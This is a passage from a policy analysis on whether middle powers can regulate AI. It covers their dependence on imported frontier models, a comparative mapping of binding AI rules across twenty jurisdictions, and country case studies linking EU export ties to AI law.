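Some conclude from this dependence that middle powers cannot regulate the most advanced developers at all. Most of the premises appear in Leicht's work. In an essay on importing AI, Leicht argues that middle powers won't build their own frontier models because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and because the leaders are expanding too fast for anyone else to catch up. They will still need such models to compete economically, run their governments and defend themselves, so Leicht argues that they should secure imports through long-term agreements with several suppliers.

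He distinguishes three risks for importers. A supplier may raise prices, ration computing power when it is scarce, or cut a country off completely. Being able to switch suppliers deals with price increases. Spreading supply across countries and building some computing capacity at home helps with rationing. A complete cutoff has only partial remedies, such as secure national infrastructure for vital uses and a less capable model from an ally as a fallback. The June suspension was a brief cutoff of this kind.

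Leicht thinks that burdening foreign AI mainly hurts the country that does it. He warns governments against regulating foreign products heavily to create demand for weaker national ones, because businesses and public services would then have to use inferior tools. This argument against protectionism doesn't condemn safety rules that apply equally to everyone. Leicht also accepts that regulation can have some force. In *The Awareness Gap* he writes that "global regulation provides some leverage", because many countries acting together could slow the spread of AI and reduce developers' revenue, though he presents this as a danger.

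A developer can leave one small country more easily than several. Suppose it earns a profit of $200 million a year in each of ten middle powers, and a new rule on how it trains its models would cost it $300 million a year however many countries adopt it. If one country adopts the rule, the developer loses less by leaving. If two adopt it, leaving both would cost $400 million, so the developer loses less by complying. The countries need to use the same wording, because complying with two different training rules might cost $600 million.

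*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends cooperation of this kind. It finds middle powers "structurally constrained" by private power, mostly in foreign hands, and argues that they tend to favour soft law. It proposes that they join the EU in a common approach combining moderate regulation with more competition among AI suppliers. More competition would weaken suppliers' threats to withdraw, since customers could switch. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

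Washington may resist such groupings. Brookings cites a Reuters report from August 2026 on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments. According to the draft, commitment to Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be a rival Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of middle powers with common AI rules. Reuters couldn't establish whether the letter would be sent.

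A government also has power that doesn't depend on whether the developer stays. Most of the duties in the EU's high-risk chapter, and in the laws modelled on it, concern uses such as lending, hiring and medical diagnosis. The banks, employers and hospitals that use these systems are inside the country and can't easily leave. If an imported model isn't good enough for medical use, the health ministry can keep it out of hospitals without requiring anything of its developer. Such rules can't make a developer change its training, but they can limit the harm a model does locally.

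### Race to the bottom, regulatory chill or coercion

Asian governments have mostly gone ahead with binding AI rules after a competitor chose lighter ones, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Japan passed a law without penalties in May 2025, but Vietnam adopted binding duties that December. South Korea let its own duties take effect in January 2026, even though companies had asked the ministry to suspend them. Thailand consulted on a looser plan in 2025, but no evidence connects this to a rival's decision.

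While facing tariffs, Malaysia and Indonesia agreed in writing to remove, for American companies, Malaysia's levy and Indonesia's local content rules. Coercion explains these concessions, but it doesn't yet explain any change to an AI safety duty. Once the agreements take effect, though, their clauses on testing and access to technology would limit what the two countries could adopt.

The weaker parts of Asia's AI laws look most like regulatory chill, especially the caution of Japan's panel and the clauses that Vietnam's drafters removed. Even here the evidence is mixed, because the panel worried mostly about Japanese companies, and Vietnam's drafters may have found the clauses unworkable.

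The American agreements may make regulatory chill more common and harder to detect. A Malaysian official considering a rule that gives a government institute access to AI models before release now has a reason to leave it out of the first draft. Researchers would then have no deleted clause or American complaint to point to as evidence.

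## AI rules compared across countries

Case studies tend to cover countries that have passed AI laws, such as South Korea and Vietnam, because countries without them leave little to study. Measuring how often middle powers tighten their AI rules requires counting both groups. Schwab and colleagues did this for twenty jurisdictions, recording what each one has and what it lacks.

### How the mapping works

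Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the team searched official gazettes, statute databases, decrees and ministry guidance. It kept 101 documents, including criminal statutes, national strategies and unpassed bills. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or contained rules aimed at risks specific to such models.

The team then divided each document into provisions, normally one per section, and kept those in four areas. Two mostly concern a model's development: assessing its risks to society, and evaluating it or checking claims about it. The other two concern what happens once people use it: prohibitions and monitoring for breaches of them, and the reporting of serious incidents.

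The comparison produced 382 provisions and 205 recorded absences. An absence counted only if the researcher had searched every type of source and an outside expert had reviewed the results without identifying a missing document. South Africa has an absence in all four areas. In an ordinary list of AI laws, it would look the same as a country that nobody had checked.

Schwab and colleagues recorded each document's legal form separately from its wording because the two often differ. For example, a Japanese guideline on government purchases of generative AI sets out what suppliers must do but creates no legally enforceable duty. A Japanese expert told the team that companies treat such guidance as an order.

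### How much of it binds

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, and about half of those are bans on particular uses of AI. Such bans were fairly easy to pass where criminal or online-safety laws already forbade the conduct, since legislators only had to extend those laws to AI-generated material. The bans have little to do with the cars, devices and software that middle powers export.

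Evaluation rules are common but rarely binding. The team found 136 in sixteen jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and only four of those require anyone to carry out an evaluation. Ninety of the 136 rely on self-assessment, usually by the company or agency whose system is under review. Thirty allow an independent evaluator, sometimes as an alternative to self-assessment. Most rules specify a type of test but not the result needed to pass.

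The mapping has limits, most of which Schwab and colleagues admit:

- It records what documents say, and only for a few jurisdictions did interviews show what companies and officials do.
- The team chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages describe this sample and not middle powers in general.
- The four areas come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them most completely.
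- A count of provisions shows how much a country has written, and a single strict section may matter more than ten mild ones.

The focus on general-purpose AI is the largest limit for this comparison. Duties on high-risk systems, which matter most to exporters, appear only where a document links them to general-purpose models. Japan counts as having no binding law even though its parliament passed an AI statute in 2025.

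### Whether South Korea makes developers test their models

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about South Korea. In their abstract, they say that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. In their section on evaluation, they count two binding duties that apply to developers: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act.

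The abstract seems more accurate. Under Article 30, which covers verification and certification, companies are only expected to try to have high-impact systems certified before offering them. CEPA also describes outside certification in South Korea as optional. The Act's binding duty on developers is in Article 32, which requires those with the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks. A developer can hardly assess such risks without testing the model, so the two readings are closer than they look.

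The confusion matters little for exporters, because Article 32 doesn't yet seem to bind any Korean company, but it shows how easy it is to miscount. No one on the team was fluent in Korean, so they used AI-assisted translation and checked it by translating the text back.

### The sample without the EU, France and Germany

The EU has 26 of the 85 binding provisions, and France and Germany have none of their own. The comparison works better without these three because none of them has to decide whether to match the EU's rules.

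Across the seventeen jurisdictions, 59 binding provisions remain. Brazil has 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, India and a financial free zone in Dubai have the other 21 between them. Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa have none.

Britain's twelve AI rules are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them binds the company that built a model. Brazil's rules concern crime, courts and elections. South Korea is the only one of the seventeen countries that has chosen to impose binding duties on developers of general-purpose models.

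Schwab and colleagues report that other jurisdictions have taken up the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but, outside South Korea, not its separate category for general-purpose models. The absence of frontier rules is weak evidence against trading up, which gives exporters a reason to want the high-risk rules but not the duties on frontier developers. Copying only the high-risk rules fits an interest in exports better than copying the whole Act would. But a simpler explanation is that a government can enforce duties on its own hospitals, banks and employers more easily than on a developer in California.

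Vietnam is not in the sample. Including it would add a binding general law but few rules on developers, because the drafters removed the separate duties on general-purpose models before the law passed.

### Exports to the EU beside legal force

If access to the European market drives AI law, countries that sell more to the EU should have stricter rules. The table below is a rough test, using 2025 EU goods imports from the partner rankings in the European Commission's *European Union, Trade in goods with Vietnam* (2026) and, for South Africa, its *European Union, Trade with South Africa* (2026). Brazil's figure is a range inferred from its total trade with the EU and its absence from the EU's ten largest suppliers and customers. Dividing by population, in rounded figures, makes large and small countries easier to compare.

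| Exporter | EU imports from it, 2025 (€ billion) | Per resident (€) | Legal force of its AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 95.7 | 17,000 | Taking over the EU AI Act |
| Switzerland | 143.2 | 16,000 | No general AI law |
| United Kingdom | 158.7 | 2,300 | No general AI law; binding rules on online safety and crime |
| South Korea | 69.7 | 1,300 | Binding general law, fines largely on hold |
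| Vietnam | 63.9 | 600 | Binding general law |
| Japan | 63.3 | 500 | General law without penalties |
| South Africa | 21.7 | 300 | No AI rules found |
| Brazil | 35–63 | 200–300 | General bill stalled; binding rules on courts, elections and crime |
| India | 69.5 | 50 | Guidelines; binding rules for online platforms |

The four Asian countries fit what trading up predicts. South Korea and Vietnam sell more to the EU per resident than Japan and India do, and they are the only two of the four with binding general AI laws. The countries outside Asia do not fit. Switzerland and the United Kingdom sell far more to the EU per resident than South Korea does, but neither has a general AI law.

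Even the favourable evidence could easily be due to chance. Norway adopts EU law under a treaty, so it made no separate decision about AI. Among the other eight countries, the two with binding general AI laws both rank in the top four. If the two laws were distributed at random, this would happen in 6 of the 28 possible arrangements, or about one time in five.

The ranking also depends on how we adjust for size. Vietnam is only just ahead of Japan, and if we divided by economic output instead of population, South Africa would rank above South Korea.

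A country's dependence on the United States should matter too. Vietnam sent 34.0 percent of its exports there in 2025 and 12.5 percent to the EU. South Korea sent 18.4 percent to the United States and 10.8 percent to the EU in 2023, according to the European Commission's *European Union, Trade in goods with South Korea* (2024). These figures are from different years, but the EU's importance to the two countries also looks similar in 2025, when it accounted for 10 percent of South Korea's total goods trade, according to the Council of the EU, and 8.7 percent of Vietnam's. Drezner's argument that smaller countries follow their main market implies that Vietnam should have stayed further from the European model than South Korea did. Instead, Vietnam requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, a requirement South Korea left out.

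Foreign investment doesn't explain the difference either. Companies from the EU hold 24.4 percent of the stock of foreign direct investment in South Korea, according to a factsheet by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026). That is by far the largest share, so South Korea was a likely place for investing up. Yet the foreign companies known to have lobbied over the Korean law were mainly American, and they wanted lighter duties.

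### Why exports of AI products would be a better measure

Total exports are a poor measure of what a country could gain from matching the AI Act. Most of what the EU buys from Vietnam, including shoes, coffee and clothing, would sell on the same terms whatever Vietnam's AI law required. The car studies avoided this problem by measuring exports of cars and parts. An equivalent study of AI would measure sales of products and services that the Act's high-risk rules cover.

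No customs category identifies goods that contain AI, but 2023 figures suggest that the relevant trade may be small. Automotive products made up 17.6 percent of the EU's imports from South Korea, but the Act leaves most AI in cars to vehicle approval. Medical devices are the clearest example of a product the Act covers directly. Most of them fall into a customs category that also includes cameras, measuring instruments and clocks. That category made up 2.3 percent of the EU's imports from South Korea and 1.7 percent of those from Vietnam. These imports equal about 0.3 percent of each country's total exports, and most of the goods contain no AI.

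These figures are too small to make an AI law a priority for either country's exporters as a group, though a few device makers may care a lot about one. But the trade could grow quickly. A phone or an industrial sensor that has no high-risk function today may have one in a few years, and a government might legislate with those future sales in mind.

Goods figures also leave out software and services. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) puts trade in digital services between the EU and India at €20 billion in 2023. That figure covers trade in both directions, much of it unrelated to AI, but it suggests that India has more at stake in the AI Act than its place at the bottom of the table implies. If so, the pattern among the Asian countries is weaker, because India has no general AI law.

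### Why nine countries can't settle the cause

South Korea and Vietnam, the two countries in this comparison with binding general AI laws, both have strong industrial policies, had foreign rules to copy, and export a great deal. Two cases are too few for any statistical method to separate these influences, even with better trade data.

The countries also influence one another. Korean legislators seem to have drawn on a Canadian bill, and Vietnam's drafters studied South Korea's and Japan's rules as well as the EU's. Similar laws in two countries may therefore not be independent decisions.

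The laws are also too new for researchers to compare each country with itself over many years, as the car studies did. Most countries in the table have not yet changed their AI rules. Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating their mapping after twelve months. Several rounds of mapping, combined with trade data by sector, would make a proper test possible.

For now, individual countries outside Asia provide the best check on whether middle powers adopt AI safety rules to win market access. They differ in how closely they are tied to the European market, and some started to copy the EU's AI Act and then stopped.

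### Norway and Switzerland

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, an agreement that extends the EU's single market to three countries outside the EU. These countries adopt the EU's single-market laws, and their firms can sell across the market much as EU firms do. CEPA reports that Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its domestic law.

Norway is the clearest case of a country accepting AI rules in return for market access, but it made that decision when it joined the European Economic Area in the 1990s. It did not weigh the AI Act against its AI companies' sales, and its exports to the EU are mostly oil and gas. Norwegian firms also get much more in return than the AI Act offers anyone else.

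Switzerland depends on the EU almost as heavily, but CEPA reports that it decided not to copy the Act. Instead it plans to adjust existing laws to carry out the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Swiss authorities want their rules to be compatible with the EU's so that Swiss firms don't suffer, but they are wary of adding EU-style requirements at home. By the end of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues had found only one Swiss document on general-purpose AI, and it wasn't binding.

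An expert who reviewed their findings attributed this to the reach of the EU AI Act. Swiss companies that sell in the EU must follow the Act anyway, so the country can rely on it without writing its own. This is the clearest answer so far to what a matching home law would add for exporters, which in the Swiss case seems to be very little. Switzerland also had reason to doubt that matching rules would protect its access, since its device makers lost their easier route into the EU in 2021 despite aligned rules.

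Trading up predicts that Swiss exporters would still want a strict home law, because it would burden rivals that sell only in Switzerland. But there may be few such rivals. Switzerland has nine million people and is next to a market of 450 million, so most Swiss firms that make regulated products probably export them.

### Canada

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government proposed in 2022, was closer to the EU's risk-based model than most bills outside Europe. It lapsed in January 2025, when a political crisis unrelated to AI ended the parliamentary session before a final vote. The government has since chosen not to revive it.

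Canada's 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises to expand the country's AI safety institute, which can test models but can't make developers act on the results. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed did not expect Canada to pass a general AI law, because the government prioritizes turning research into business. The expert also said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight, since the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

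Most of Canada's exports go to the United States, so its retreat fits Drezner's expectation that countries lean towards their main market. The expert's explanation is closer to industrial policy or regulatory chill. Canada tightened its car emission limits to match those of its largest export market, but the United States has no federal AI law for it to match.

### Brazil, Chile and Peru

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024. The bill sorts systems by risk, as the EU does, and CEPA reports that industry pressure had already weakened some of its duties on high-risk systems. If exporters wanted the law to burden their rivals, they would have pushed for stricter duties. At the end of July 2026, the bill was still in committee in the lower house.

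Meanwhile, other Brazilian bodies have made binding rules in their own fields. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to report serious problems with generative AI within 72 hours and to have impact assessments of their AI audited. Schwab and colleagues found no other reporting rule outside the EU that states both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The electoral court has regulated synthetic campaign material. These rules address domestic concerns about fair trials and elections.

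Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024, the same month the EU gave final approval to the AI Act. A Chilean expert described the government's later substitute text as closely modelled on the Act and said that universities, businesses and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill, and two experts did not expect it to advance in its present form.

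Chilean officials seem to have imitated foreign AI rules in a bill that no strong domestic group wanted to defend. Exporters had little reason to defend it because Chile exports mostly copper, fruit and fish. A consumer agency has achieved more than the bill so far. It recommended that businesses disclose their use of AI to customers. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

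Peru went further on paper, with two AI laws that echo the EU's approach and seventeen more bills by CEPA's count. CEPA also cites analysts who doubt that the country can enforce them. Schwab and colleagues looked only for rules on general-purpose AI and found little beyond a criminal statute, with no duty to assess risks, test models or report incidents. Both accounts can be true because a country can adopt the EU's general vocabulary without any of its duties on developers. Like Chile, Peru exports mainly minerals and food, so access to the European market is an unlikely reason for its AI laws.

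### Strict bills in countries with small AI industries

Outside the EU, only Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have written bills that would require AI providers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report incidents. Schwab and colleagues observe that countries with larger AI industries mostly chose voluntary approaches, though they don't claim that one caused the other. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected countries to be most likely to imitate the EU where no large AI companies would oppose it. The four bills fit that expectation, but none had passed by the end of July 2026, and other kinds of businesses also opposed the bills in Brazil and Chile.

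The pattern is also evidence against a race to the bottom, at least in draft laws. Kenya and Nigeria need foreign investment in computing more than most countries in the sample, yet they have proposed some of the strictest duties. Fear of losing investors could still explain why the bills haven't passed, but so could slow parliaments and weak support.

African governments have not simply borrowed from the EU. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 strategy, which groups risks by whether they affect the environment, data and fairness, the wider economy, or African values. The EU instead ranks uses of AI by how dangerous they are. An earlier Nigerian bill listed ethical principles and required risk assessments but had no risk levels.

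Bhatti argues that the EU's economic weight forces poorer countries to adopt its digital rules, which she treats as a form of coercion. South Africa fits this argument on data protection but has done almost nothing on AI. By Bhatti's figures, the EU accounts for 40 percent of South Africa's e-commerce trade, and South Africa has passed a data protection law similar to Europe's. But the government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, and Schwab and colleagues found no other document in the country that met their test.
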